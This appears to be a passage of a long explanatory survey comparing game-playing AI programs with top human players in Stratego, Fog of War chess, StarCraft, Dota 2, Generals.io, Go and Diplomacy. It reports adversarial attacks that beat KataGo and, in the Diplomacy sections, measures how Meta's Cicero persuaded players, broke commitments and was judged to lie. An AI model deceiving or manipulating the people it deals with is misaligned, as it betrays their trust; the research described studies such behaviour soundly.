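Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, has three main parts. The first is its policy, which they trained through self-play, with the program playing against copies of itself. One neural network learned to arrange the 40 pieces, and another learned to choose moves and estimate who was winning. Both started without any human games.

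Self-play is less stable when information is hidden. A strategy can beat its predecessor but lose to the one before that, so training can go in circles. Sokota and colleagues controlled this by rewarding randomness and limiting how far the policy could move in one update. They allowed large updates and rewarded randomness strongly early on, then gradually reduced both. When they reduced the reward for randomness too quickly, the system improved fast at first but became predictable, often easy to exploit, and unable to learn much more.

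Another network estimated how the hidden pieces were arranged. Self-play games record the true arrangement, so the network could learn to predict it from what one player had seen. It could then sample possible arrangements according to their likelihood.

Ataraxos used both in a search before each move. It sampled possible arrangements of the enemy pieces, tried its candidate moves against them, and continued each line for 40 turns with its own policy playing both sides. It then averaged the estimated results, shifted some probability towards the better moves, and chose its move at random using the new probabilities. The search took about 1.3 seconds.

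On the researchers' own Elo scale, the policy without search rated 2,095 and the full system 2,218. Search with a crude belief model, which assumed that the opponent moved at random, rated 2,148. So inferring the opponent's pieces from his moves accounted for a good part of the gain from search, although the error ranges overlap slightly.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, using 16 graphics processors for a week and another four for four days. The researchers estimate that DeepNash cost between $3 million and $4.5 million and used about 5.5 billion games, compared with about 160 million for Ataraxos. In Stratego, better methods mattered far more than money, even though hidden information on this scale had seemed to require huge resources.

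### Ataraxos against the champion

In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. The series lasted three weeks, which gave him time to prepare between games. He knew that the program would not adapt to him, so he could keep exploiting any weakness he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the program. Niemeijer received $1,000 for taking part, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw.

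Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four. Counting a draw as half a win, its win rate was 85%, equivalent to a lead of about 300 Elo points. If Ataraxos and Niemeijer had been equally likely to win each of the 16 decisive games, Ataraxos would have won 15 or more of them about once in 3,900 such series. The size of its lead is less certain. If the games are treated as independent, the result is consistent with any true win rate between roughly 73% and 97%. Their independence is doubtful because Niemeijer adapted.

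Max Roelofs, three times runner-up at the world championship, says the margins between top human players are "razor thin" because everyone has to take risks. Sokota and colleagues say that no one had ever won at the highest level of play by as large a margin as Ataraxos did. Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees of varying strength at the August 2025 world championship. Because the opponents were mixed, these games are better evidence of its reliability against different styles than of its lead over the best players.

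Players who studied the games noticed that the program departed far from expert custom. It often put valuable pieces near the front, and sometimes hid its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. It rarely used some popular bluffs, and it used others that experts consider far too risky. It accepted draws in the opening when pressing on would have been a losing bet, and when it was behind it stalled in ways that some players find rude. Gabriele Farina, one of its designers, says in Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) that people may get scared when their most valuable piece is exposed, but the program does not overcorrect or give away hidden information.

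A program built with the same methods beat three of the four top-ranked players at Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces a side.

Ataraxos itself probably falls some way short of the best possible play. Its search imitates a single step of training, which limits how much it can improve on the policy, and its designers expect better searches to make it stronger. Kubicek and colleagues tested a method that takes many such steps, and in Battleship a program using it won more than 80% of its games against the same program without it.

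### Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess uses the ordinary pieces, but players see only the squares their own pieces can move to, and they win by capturing the king. Nothing is dealt at random, so all the uncertainty comes from the players' own choices. Zhang and Sandholm point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026) that if a player never randomised and the opponent knew that player's full strategy, the opponent would in effect be playing regular chess while the player was still in the fog.

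The ending with only two kings shows how random play can protect a player. In regular chess it is an immediate draw. In Fog of War chess play continues, but a king with two adjacent safe squares can secure at least a draw by picking one at random and then moving back and forth between them. An enemy king that comes close has an even chance of being captured.

Zhang and Sandholm's program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position that fits what it has seen, usually no more than a million. On each move it picks a few hundred of them at random and builds a tree of possible continuations from them, using the regular chess program Stockfish to score positions. It computes an approximate equilibrium for the tree, extends the tree along the promising lines, and repeats until time runs out.

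The poker methods would have failed in Fog of War chess, because they also have to cover what each player knows about what the other knows, and so on, which can bring in 10^18 positions. Obscuro leaves out positions that matter only many levels into this reasoning. This shortcut has no mathematical guarantee, but it works well in practice.

Obscuro, which ran on one desktop computer, won 97 of 100 completed games against people of varying strength. It then played 20 games over two days against the top-ranked player on the main website for the game, who could analyse the first ten overnight. Obscuro won 16 and lost 4, a lead of about 240 Elo points.

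The program also bluffs. In one game against itself, it captured on a defended square with an unsupported bishop. The other side couldn't see whether a queen stood behind the bishop, so it could not recapture without risking its own queen. Such risks mean a strong player sometimes loses badly. Zhang and Sandholm say that most games, including most of the 20 against the top player, were decided when one side lost pieces to a threat it could not see. They consider this a feature of good play, in which stronger players take better risks and force their opponents into worse ones.

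The Obscuro paper also gives an example of the difference between equilibrium play and exploiting an opponent. In one endgame, a side slightly behind can give up a rook for an even chance of capturing the king at once. That is probably the best choice against a perfect opponent, but against a weak one it may be better to play on and wait for mistakes. Obscuro does not try to judge its opponent, so another program might beat weak players more often.

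More computing time kept improving Obscuro's play, but by less and less. When its time per move doubled from a sixteenth of a second to an eighth, it scored 56.4% against the version with less time, a gain of about 45 Elo points. Doubling from 8 seconds to 16 gained about 16 Elo points. These diminishing returns limit what the program can gain from faster hardware, though a better method could still improve on it.

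### Thin margins and wide gaps

The table uses the Elo formula to put the matches against named or top-ranked players on one scale. The scale is only approximate in games like these because heavy randomisation can narrow the margins between players, as Sokota and colleagues warn.

| Match | Won–lost–drawn | Effective win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego, against Niemeijer | 15–1–4 | 85% | 301 |
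| Fog of War chess, against the top-ranked player | 16–4–0 | 80% | 241 |
| Barrage Stratego, against Niemeijer | 31–14–5 | 67% | 123 |
| Barrage, no search, against Sébastien Crot (ranked 3rd) | 36–12–2 | 74% | 182 |
| Barrage, no search, against Axel Hangg (ranked 4th) | 29–17–4 | 62% | 85 |
| Barrage, no search, against Niemeijer (ranked 1st) | 26–21–3 | 55% | 35 |

The top Stratego players were close to one another in skill and far below the program Ataraxos. Anyone judging by the players' results could reasonably have concluded that they were near the ceiling and that luck decided the rest. This is an example of the paradox of skill: the experts shared habits and played at a similar level, so luck had more influence on who won. Anyone with a board and an opponent could have tested many of the customs that Ataraxos broke.

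Speed might explain part of the gap. Niemeijer had 15 minutes a game plus three seconds a move, and Obscuro's opponent had three minutes plus two seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that people lose at chess mainly because they are slower, could fairly say that these matches tested quick thinking. But Stratego players can spend years choosing their starting arrangements, and experts found Ataraxos's arrangements strange. Nobody has measured how much those arrangements helped it win. The poker professionals also had time to study in the evenings, and they still lost.

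The size of the expert community matters too. Stratego and Fog of War chess have few serious players, and a larger community might have found some of the strategies they missed. This explanation is weaker for poker. Professionals had played no-limit hold'em for large sums for years, which gave them a strong incentive to find better strategies, and a program still played clearly better than they did.

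It is less clear how far these results carry over to war or business. Brown and Sandholm and the university's announcement list both among the uses they foresee for Libratus's methods, though Brown and Sandholm also have an ownership interest in the company that exclusively licensed the technology. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Ataraxos learned from 163 million complete games, each played under the true rules.

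Its designers also showed that search can go wrong when it relies too much on a model. When they removed the constraint that kept the search close to the trained policy, the rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, far below the 2,095 of the policy with no search. The search had tuned its moves to quirks of the program's own network that other opponents did not share. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules but an imperfect model of the opponent. A planner whose simulator also got the rules wrong would be at greater risk of this kind of failure.

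The hidden facts in these games also come from a known list. A Stratego player doesn't know which piece stands where, but knows which 40 pieces the enemy began with, and Obscuro can list every position its opponent might have. But a general may face a weapon that nobody on his side has imagined, and a firm may lose its market to a company it did not count as a rival. Some decisions in war or business do have fixed rules and a complete list of possibilities, such as what to bid in an auction with published rules. The evidence from these games applies more directly to those decisions, and there may be a lot of room above the experts who make them, even when those experts seem evenly matched.

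## StarCraft, Dota 2 and other real-time strategy games

In a real-time strategy game, unlike in poker or Stratego, both sides act at once and the game continues while a player thinks. A program can therefore win by planning better or by acting faster and more precisely, and only the planning advantage shows how much human strategy could improve.

### What these games add

StarCraft II is a science-fiction wargame, usually for two players. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources. Players spend these on more workers, soldiers or research into better weapons. More workers bring in more resources later but leave the base weak until then, so the right choice depends on what the opponent is building. Fog of war hides most of what the opponent is building, so players have to send scouts. A player takes thousands of actions in a game of about ten minutes. *Grandmaster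 level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) counts about 10^26 possible choices at each step.

In Dota 2, two teams of five each defend a base, and every player controls one hero. The program OpenAI Five chose roughly 20,000 actions per hero in a game of about 45 minutes, while a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves.

An early lead in these games tends to grow, because a player with more land or workers can build a larger army and use it to take more land, so one bad decision in the opening can matter more than many good ones later.

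### Fast hands or better plans

AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program from DeepMind, first beat professionals in December 2018. It won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who was not playing his usual race (one of the game's three factions), and 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, who was playing his. DeepMind had limited how often the program could act, and in the second game against MaNa it averaged 180 actions a minute to his 270.

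*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), from Grace's research group AI Impacts, shows that these averages are misleading. MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute, over five seconds early in the game, when he was switching between his workers and his main building without giving new orders. AlphaStar's five-second peak of 495 came in battle, where most actions were precise orders to individual units. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute during combat, and he was not confident that anyone had exceeded 450. AlphaStar's combat peak was nearly 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Skilled control of single units lets a smaller army beat a larger one, so Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, although he thinks this is hard to establish.

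That version of AlphaStar also saw all the visible parts of the map at once, while a person sees one screen at a time. In January 2019 MaNa beat a version that had to move a camera around the map. He found a situation in which it repeatedly mishandled its units, and he kept exploiting that weakness. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and a shorter training time caused the loss, but he also considers that the flaw may have been there all along.

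A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* disputes the division between speed and strategy. The commenter argues that players can click fast enough to control single units but cannot work out quickly enough where each unit should go. On this view, AlphaStar's advantage in battle was fast thinking, which is also how Narayanan and Kapoor explain the machines' lead at chess.

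Canaan and colleagues (2019) doubt that any game offers a fair comparison between people and AI, because AI systems differ from people, and from one another, in so many ways. Fairness matters less for the catastrophe argument, since nobody would limit an AI's speed in a real conflict. But if most of AI's advantage in these games came from speed, it would carry over only to conflicts in which people have too little time to think.

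### AlphaStar's league and its rank

For the version published in 2019, Vinyals and colleagues imposed stricter limits. AlphaStar could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, had to move a camera, and reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. It also decided in advance when to look at the game next, on average 370 milliseconds later. TLO, who advised the team and co-authored the paper, judged its control excellent but not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. In smaller experiments, both tighter and looser action limits made the program weaker. The looser limit may have done so because the program spent its training on refining small fights and learned fewer strategies.

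AlphaStar first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games. StarCraft strategies often beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors, so an agent that then played only against itself could have kept returning to the same strategies. To avoid this, Vinyals and colleagues trained a league of twelve agents. Three main agents, one for each race, played against themselves and past members of the league, with more games against those they found hardest to beat. Three "main exploiters" trained to beat the current main agents, and six "league exploiters" searched for strategies that would defeat the whole league. The researchers regularly added saved copies of the agents as new opponents, and after 44 days the league had almost 900 players. Across the whole league, they counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter, but only about 200 among the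 main agents alone.

The published AlphaStar was not superhuman. Its three main agents reached ratings of 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 on StarCraft II's public ladder, above 99.8% of about 90,000 ranked European players. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* put the program in the top 0.15%, so about 135 players could have ranked above it. The professional player TLO had a rating of 6,334. By the rating formula that Vinyals and colleagues used, he would win about 54% of games against the best of the three agents and 81% against the weakest.

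AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues note that the test did not measure how exploitable it was under repeated play. We can also learn little from the ladder results about how well StarCraft can be played, because AlphaStar was penalised throughout training for departing from human-like play. It learned far less well without human games, but the penalty may also have kept it away from strategies that people had never tried.

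### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's Dota 2 program, learned without human games. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Its designers rewarded it for intermediate successes, such as collecting resources, and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as the order in which heroes buy equipment. It could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the matches excluded a few items.

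OpenAI Five had a smaller speed advantage than the early AlphaStar. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while people take about 250 in laboratory tests and probably longer during a game. It also received all the visible information at once, while a human player has to click around to collect it. Copies of one network controlled all five heroes from nearly identical information, so the team had less need to communicate than five people do.

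In August 2018 OpenAI Five lost two of three games to Team Secret, a professional team, and both its games at the Dota 2 world championship. From October it won all twelve of its recorded games against professional teams, including a 2–0 victory over the world champions, OG, in April 2019. A team has a one-in-four chance of beating an equal opponent 2–0, so that match alone is weak evidence. The chance of a team winning twelve games in a row against equal opponents is about one in 4,000.

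OpenAI then let the public play against the program for four days, to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 that people abandoned. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, two teams seemed to have worked out how to beat it.

Some of its advantage seems to have come from better plans. It moved heroes between areas of the map much more often than people do, and it kept badly wounded heroes fighting when the risk was worth taking. It also used powerful abilities readily, whereas people tend to save them for a better opportunity.

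Berner and colleagues trained a new version from scratch under the final rules, using about a fifth as much computation. It won more than 98% of games against the version that had beaten OG, a lead of over 670 Elo points, and was still improving when they stopped training. Its gain against human teams may have been smaller, because a program can learn to exploit the weaknesses of a similar program. Still, the version that beat the world champions was clearly some way below the best possible play.

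### Generals.io

Later programs reached the top of other games with much less training. Ataraxos did so in Stratego, and another program did so in Generals.io, a simple online war game. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained the Generals.io program for seven days on four graphics processors (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). AlphaStar's league used about 600 times as many chip-hours, although the chips were different and StarCraft is a far larger game.

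Each player in Generals.io owns squares on a grid and tries to capture the enemy's general, which stands on a hidden square. Generals and castles produce a soldier every second turn, and each ordinary square a player owns produces one every 50 turns. Capturing a neutral castle uses up 40 to 50 soldiers, which weakens the player at first but leads to a larger army later. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them. A scoreboard shows each side's total land and soldiers, from which a careful player can infer what the other is doing.

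A player can make at most one move per half-second turn, so the program could not win by making more moves. It could still think faster than a person. Running on a laptop, it chose each move in about 32 milliseconds, while a person has to assess the whole board in half a second.

The program learned only by playing against its current self, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost. A player moving at random almost never finds the enemy general, so Straka and colleagues first placed the two generals close together, then moved them further apart each time the program won at least 60% of test games against a random player. On the public ladder, they used an average of roughly the last thousand versions of the network. This average played better than the latest version.

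The program played on the ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 and finished first in all ten weekly standings. It won 946 of 1,147 rated games, or 82.5%. The table groups its results against human players by ladder rating and also gives its complete record up to 20 September against the two players who reached the highest human rating. The last column applies the Elo formula to each result.

| Opponent | Won–lost | Win rate | Elo lead |
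|---|---|---|---|
| Rated under 80 | 306–40 | 88.4% | 353 |
| Rated 80–89 | 198–37 | 84.3% | 291 |
| Rated 90–99 | 263–67 | 79.7% | 238 |
| Rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 69.6% | 144 |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 73.8% | 180 |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64.0% | 100 |

Players on the site consider Mithraaaa the best of all time. The record against him is strong evidence that the program is better, since an equal player would almost never win 189 of 256 games. The record against shimatetsu is weaker evidence, because an equal player would do at least that well about 3% of the time.

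Straka and colleagues also recalculated all players' Elo ratings from 173,776 ranked games. The program led the next-best player by 137 to 156 points, depending on how strongly each new game changed a rating. The chance that another player was rated at least as high was 0.3% when ratings reflected about the last 40 games and 25% when they reflected only about the last ten. These leads are smaller than the 240 to 300 points by which programs beat the best players at Fog of War chess and Stratego.

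### Why the program still loses one game in four

Mithraaaa won 67 of the 256 Generals.io games against the program. If he won all of them through luck that no opponent could have overcome, the program is already at the ceiling, and even a perfect player would win only about three-quarters of games against him without studying his habits. If he won many of them because the program made mistakes, there is still room to play better than the program does.

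Luck plays a part. The computer draws the map and places the generals at random. Nothing after that is random, but both sides move at once and cannot see most of the board, so they often have to guess. Straka and colleagues found one part of the network that seems to track where the enemy general might be. On turns after the armies had met but before the program had seen the general, that part pointed to the right block of nine squares 32% of the time.

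But luck does not simply hand the opponent a quarter of the games. Four regular opponents, two of them programs, never had a rating of 80 or more when they met the new program, and it won 49 of its 50 games against them. If every opponent had a one-in-four chance of winning through luck, a record that good would occur about once in 100,000 times. A strong player may still make better use of a lucky start than a weak one. (The program's lower win rate against everyone rated under 80 may partly reflect strong players on newer accounts, which the site rates cautiously at first.)

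Playing each map twice, with the players swapping starting positions for the second game, would show how much the map matters. If whoever had a particular starting position usually won, the map would be deciding the games. The organisers of the Libratus poker match used the same idea when they gave paired professionals each other's cards.

A stronger program could test whether the current one has reached a ceiling. If it beat the current one easily and lost fewer games to Mithraaaa, many of the current losses would have been avoidable. Recent progress suggests that such a result is likely. Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, reported that their earlier program won only about 10% of games against the top five players, which put it about 380 Elo points behind them. A year later, the new program led the top two by 100 and 180 Elo points. It also beat the old one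 22–1, and its only loss came from a connection failure. Progress that fast is unlikely to have stopped exactly at the ceiling, although nobody has yet shown that a better program exists.

Longer training has already removed one apparent limit. In 2025 Straka and Schmid found that a program trained by plain self-play became too aggressive and easy to exploit, so they added rewards for holding more land and soldiers. The 2026 program was trained without these rewards. In the later experiments, programs with the extra rewards led those without them by about 150 Elo points after 24 hours of training and by about 90 after 48.

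Another test is to train an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of the program. If that opponent won most of its games, the program would have mistakes that a better version could fix. If no opponent could win much more than half its games, luck would be the better explanation for the program's losses. Human players have partly tried this by playing the program repeatedly, without much success. After 8 June, the program won 5 of 7 games against Mithraaaa and 7 of 8 against shimatetsu. These are few games, and people cannot try nearly as many strategies as a program can.

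### Unusual strategies that beat Go programs

Researchers have run this test on Go, a board game with no hidden information, in which the best programs are far stronger than any human. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It learned to capture large groups of stones that KataGo had connected in a ring. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions per move, so more search alone did not solve the problem. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the method and convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

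KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an attacker trained further against the December 2023 version still won 65% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. In February 2024 the developers added positions from that attack too. Another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The extra training made the attack less effective but did not remove the weakness, which the new attackers exploited with differently shaped rings. According to the paper, people can easily handle these shapes.

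A program can be much better than every human on average and still lose to a specific strategy that most opponents never try. An Elo rating doesn't reveal this weakness because it reflects only the opponents a player has met. Such losses weaken any claim that a superhuman system would win every contest, and they show that even KataGo is well short of perfect play.

It is less clear whether people could use such a weakness in a real conflict. The attackers could play KataGo as often as they liked, and it did not change between games. People who faced a stronger system only once could not practise this way. But the human player beat a range of programs, so people may be able to find a weakness in a system they can practise against and use it against a similar one.

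## Diplomacy: alliances and negotiation among several players

The StarCraft, Go and Stratego programs each faced one opponent, and OpenAI Five faced one opposing team. Diplomacy is a board game for seven rivals who need one another's help. A player's result depends partly on whom the other six choose to support, just as a state's success depends partly on whom other states support.

### The rules that force players to cooperate

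Each player runs one European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres. Players begin with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and a player wins outright by holding 18 centres.

All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, including a rival's. If one unit attacks a region that another is holding, neither moves. With support from a second unit, the attack succeeds by two to one. Since the powers start about equally strong, a player without allies can rarely advance.

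Before giving orders, the players negotiate in private, two at a time. Their promises aren't binding, so an ally who promised support may attack instead, and the victim learns of it only when everyone reveals their orders.

Most games end without an outright winner, and players then often share the points in proportion to the square of the number of centres each holds. A player with 10 centres, against rivals with 8, 8, 4 and 4, gets 100/260 of the points, or 38%. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

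### Why equilibrium play no longer protects a player

With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees that a player at least breaks even. For example, suppose Ann, Bob and Cat each put a coin in a pot and secretly write down the name of one of the others. If two players name each other, they split the three coins. Otherwise everyone takes a coin back.

Suppose Ann and Bob name each other. Neither can gain by writing something else, and Cat loses her coin whatever she writes. All three are playing a Nash equilibrium, and unlimited intelligence would not help Cat unless she could talk to Ann or Bob first.

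Diplomacy has many possible conventions, and they can be incompatible. Two allies attacking a third player must agree on which unit moves and which supports, because a support order works only if it matches the move exactly. Either choice is fine if both allies expect it, but a player who learned one convention will fail among partners who use the other.

Rivals can also combine against whoever is ahead. Experienced players often cooperate to keep anyone from reaching 18 centres, so draws are common among them. At the start, any six players have at least 18 units between them, while the seventh has three or four. If the six worked together perfectly, even a perfect player could hardly win. But each of them would rather leave the fighting to the others, and nobody can enforce an agreement to cooperate. How well a perfect player can do therefore depends on how well the rivals cooperate.

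### Programs that played without talk

Researchers began with a version of the game in which players only submit orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program from Facebook's AI laboratory that learned entirely through self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA scored 87% over 26 games against top human specialists, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand.

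In the seven-player game, DORA scored only 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier program that had learned from human games. A single SearchBot scored 1.1% against six DORAs. The researchers also trained a second DORA from a different random start, and one copy of either version scored between 3% and 8% against six copies of the other. Each program had apparently learned to play well by conventions that no other program shared. Pluribus, the six-player poker program, did not have this problem, possibly because poker gives players few opportunities to cooperate.

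The same laboratory, by then part of Meta, next built Diplodocus, which Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained to seek points without straying too far from human habits. In simplified form, its planning method weighs each possible move like this:

probability of a move ∝ (how often people play it) × e^(Q/λ)

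Q is the score the program expects from a move, and a larger λ gives more weight to human habit. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B's Q is 0.1 higher. With λ at 0.1, the method chooses B about 40% of the time. With λ at 0.01, it chooses B almost always. Diplodocus used a range of λ values to predict its rivals' moves, since some people play more by habit than others, and a very small λ to choose its own.

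The researchers tested four programs in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who knew that a program was playing but not which power it controlled. The two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, and ranked first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The best-ranked human was only 19 Elo points behind the leading program, and the researchers say the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus beats the best people.

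### How Cicero combined planning with conversation

In 2022 Meta presented Cicero, a program that played the full game and negotiated in English. One part of it planned moves and another wrote messages (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

The planner predicted what each player would do from the board and from Cicero's conversations with them, again balancing human habit against expected score. It then chose the orders that did best against those predictions. Before Cicero wrote to a player, the planner also picked the orders most useful to Cicero among those the player seemed likely to accept. Cicero's own orders and those it wanted from the other player together formed what the researchers call an intent.

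A language model turned the intent into a message. If Cicero planned to enter Bulgaria with a partner's help, the model might write a request for the partner's support there. Filters then removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or revealed too much. Cicero recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message.

Meta had trained the language model on 12.9 million messages from human games, after automatically labelling each message with the orders it seemed to be about. In 126 test situations, experts judged 93% of the model's messages consistent with the plan, compared with 83% when the model was given the position but not the plan.

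The planner also made Cicero harder to fool. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) gives an example in which a model that only imitated people was playing England. It was 94% likely to send an army to Norway, but after Russia thanked it for agreeing to go to Belgium, although it had agreed to nothing, it became 85% likely to go there. In human games such thanks usually follow a real agreement, so the model associated them with the move, even though they gave England no reason to make it. Cicero's planner checked whether the move was good for England.

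Cicero's messages were mostly honest because they described the orders it intended to give when it wrote them, though it could change its plan afterwards. It planned its conversations only around the current turn's moves and did not consider how a message might affect a relationship later in the game.

### What "human level" meant

Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and nobody told the others that one of them was a program. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points. Its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, since the six in each game shared the remaining 74.2%. Cicero therefore scored more than double its opponents' average, but 1.8 times an equal share of one seventh.

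Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The one player above it in that smaller group had an average score of 35% over 11 games. Overall, Cicero came tenth of 83, but six of the nine people above it had played only once.

These averages are too uncertain to show whether that player was better than Cicero. Diplodocus's average had a standard error of 4 points after 50 games, which implies that a single game's score typically varies by about 28 points. If scores in Cicero's games varied as much, the standard error was about 4.5 points for Cicero's average and about 8.5 for the human's. Luck alone would often produce a gap of about 9 points, the difference between them.

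The trial therefore showed that Cicero was much better than the average league player and comparable to the strongest, but it didn't show that it was superhuman. The league's players varied in ability, and 14 of the 82 opponents scored nothing.

The short turns probably helped Cicero too. It used a separate machine for its conversation with each rival, while a person had to read and type to six people one at a time. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure also hid its mistakes, and they expect longer negotiation periods to be a harder test.

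### Whether Cicero won by tactics or persuasion

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues asked how much Cicero's conversation contributed to its success. They first ran 180 games in which Cicero controlled all seven powers but only three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three wrote freely, exchanged only information about moves, or sent random messages from old games.

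The kind of messages the three powers could write made almost no difference. The best kind of conversation added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% range −0.5 to 0.9), while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. But Meta's simulations suggest that talk has some value. When one Cicero neither wrote messages nor used those it received, it averaged 10.5% against six ordinary copies, well below an equal share of 14.3%.

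Wongkamjan and colleagues then held 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Cicero won 20 of them, but this overstates its lead because it played 99 of the 168 seats. If every player had been equally good, Cicero would have won about 14 games, with about a 1% chance of winning 20 or more. The average final centre count is better evidence. Cicero averaged more centres than people did with every power, by 7.9 to 1.0 as Austria but only 4.1 to 3.9 as Italy.

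To measure persuasion, the researchers asked the human players to enter their planned moves before each negotiation and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient had not planned the move but then made it. The researchers used a program to count successful suggestions and broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a move and did something else. About 8% of messages from both people and Cicero contained an attempt to persuade.

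| Sender and recipient | Suggestions that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as successful as Cicero at persuading other people. The figures for broken commitments are less reliable, because about half the cases the program flagged were false alarms.

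Cicero may have been weak at persuasion partly because players were prejudiced against it. They knew that some of their rivals were programs, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which. They marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people, although Cicero seems to have broken its word less often. They also lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero, compared with 2% of their messages to one another. The experiment can't separate the effect of how well Cicero argued from the effect of how little people trusted a program.

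Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero won through strategy and had not mastered communication. A player with Cicero's tactics and a good human's persuasiveness would probably do better than either Cicero or the human, though being more persuasive might also make it seem more threatening.

### Language models since Cicero

Cicero's language model had 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), which is small by current standards. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game without special training. A model with 24 billion parameters could reliably finish games. In their comparisons, larger models played best, but smaller ones still played adequately. They also ran case studies on persuasion and aggressive play.

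*DipLLM* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to play Diplomacy without communication between players, and compares it with a pool of earlier programs that includes Cicero. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses a language model to classify the negotiation tactics of people and programs and to relate them to success in the game. Its premise is that earlier work looked mainly at who won and neglected the conversations.

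Tests in which programs play one another can mislead, as Meta found with Cicero. When Cicero sent about four times as many messages, its average score against six programs that imitated people rose from 32% to 50%. The imitators had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, so almost any messages got them to cooperate. Against six copies of Cicero, the same version averaged only 15.7%, barely above an equal share. A language model that beats other language models at Diplomacy may likewise have found a weakness that experienced people don't have.

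### Coalitions or too little effort

The best programs have a much smaller lead over people at Diplomacy than at Stratego. One explanation is that a single player can't easily excel at Diplomacy, because rivals combine against a visible threat. Some players in Meta's early games without talk said they had tried to identify the program to attack it, but they often couldn't tell which player it was. On this view, Diplodocus and Cicero did well partly because they were anonymous, and a stronger program would lose more from being recognised than it would gain from better play.

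The 2024 games do not test this, because although the players could often recognise Cicero, it usually held four of the seven seats, so the humans could not outnumber it. There is also some reason to doubt it, since a strong player can attract allies, at least until it looks dangerous. When three experts reviewed Diplodocus's games without knowing which player was which, each named one of its two versions as the strongest program and one as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

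The other explanation is that few researchers have worked on the game and programs are still improving. In a mixed pool of programs, SearchBot, from 2020, scored 7% on average, while the two versions of Diplodocus, from 2022, scored 28% and 29%. Cicero still had obvious room to improve, because it ignored long-term relationships and was less persuasive than people. But Meta's effort was sizable. The Cicero paper has 26 authors, and the team trained the language model on 256 graphics processors.

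To test whether coalitions or program quality sets the limit, a program could play six experts at a time, with the experts told which player it is in only half the games. If coalitions set the limit, its score should fall towards 14.3% (an equal share among seven players) or lower once the experts know. If program quality does, better programs should keep scoring higher even when the experts know. If a program easily beat Cicero in other tests but did no better than Cicero against experts who didn't know which player it was, that would suggest a different limit, perhaps luck in who allies with whom.

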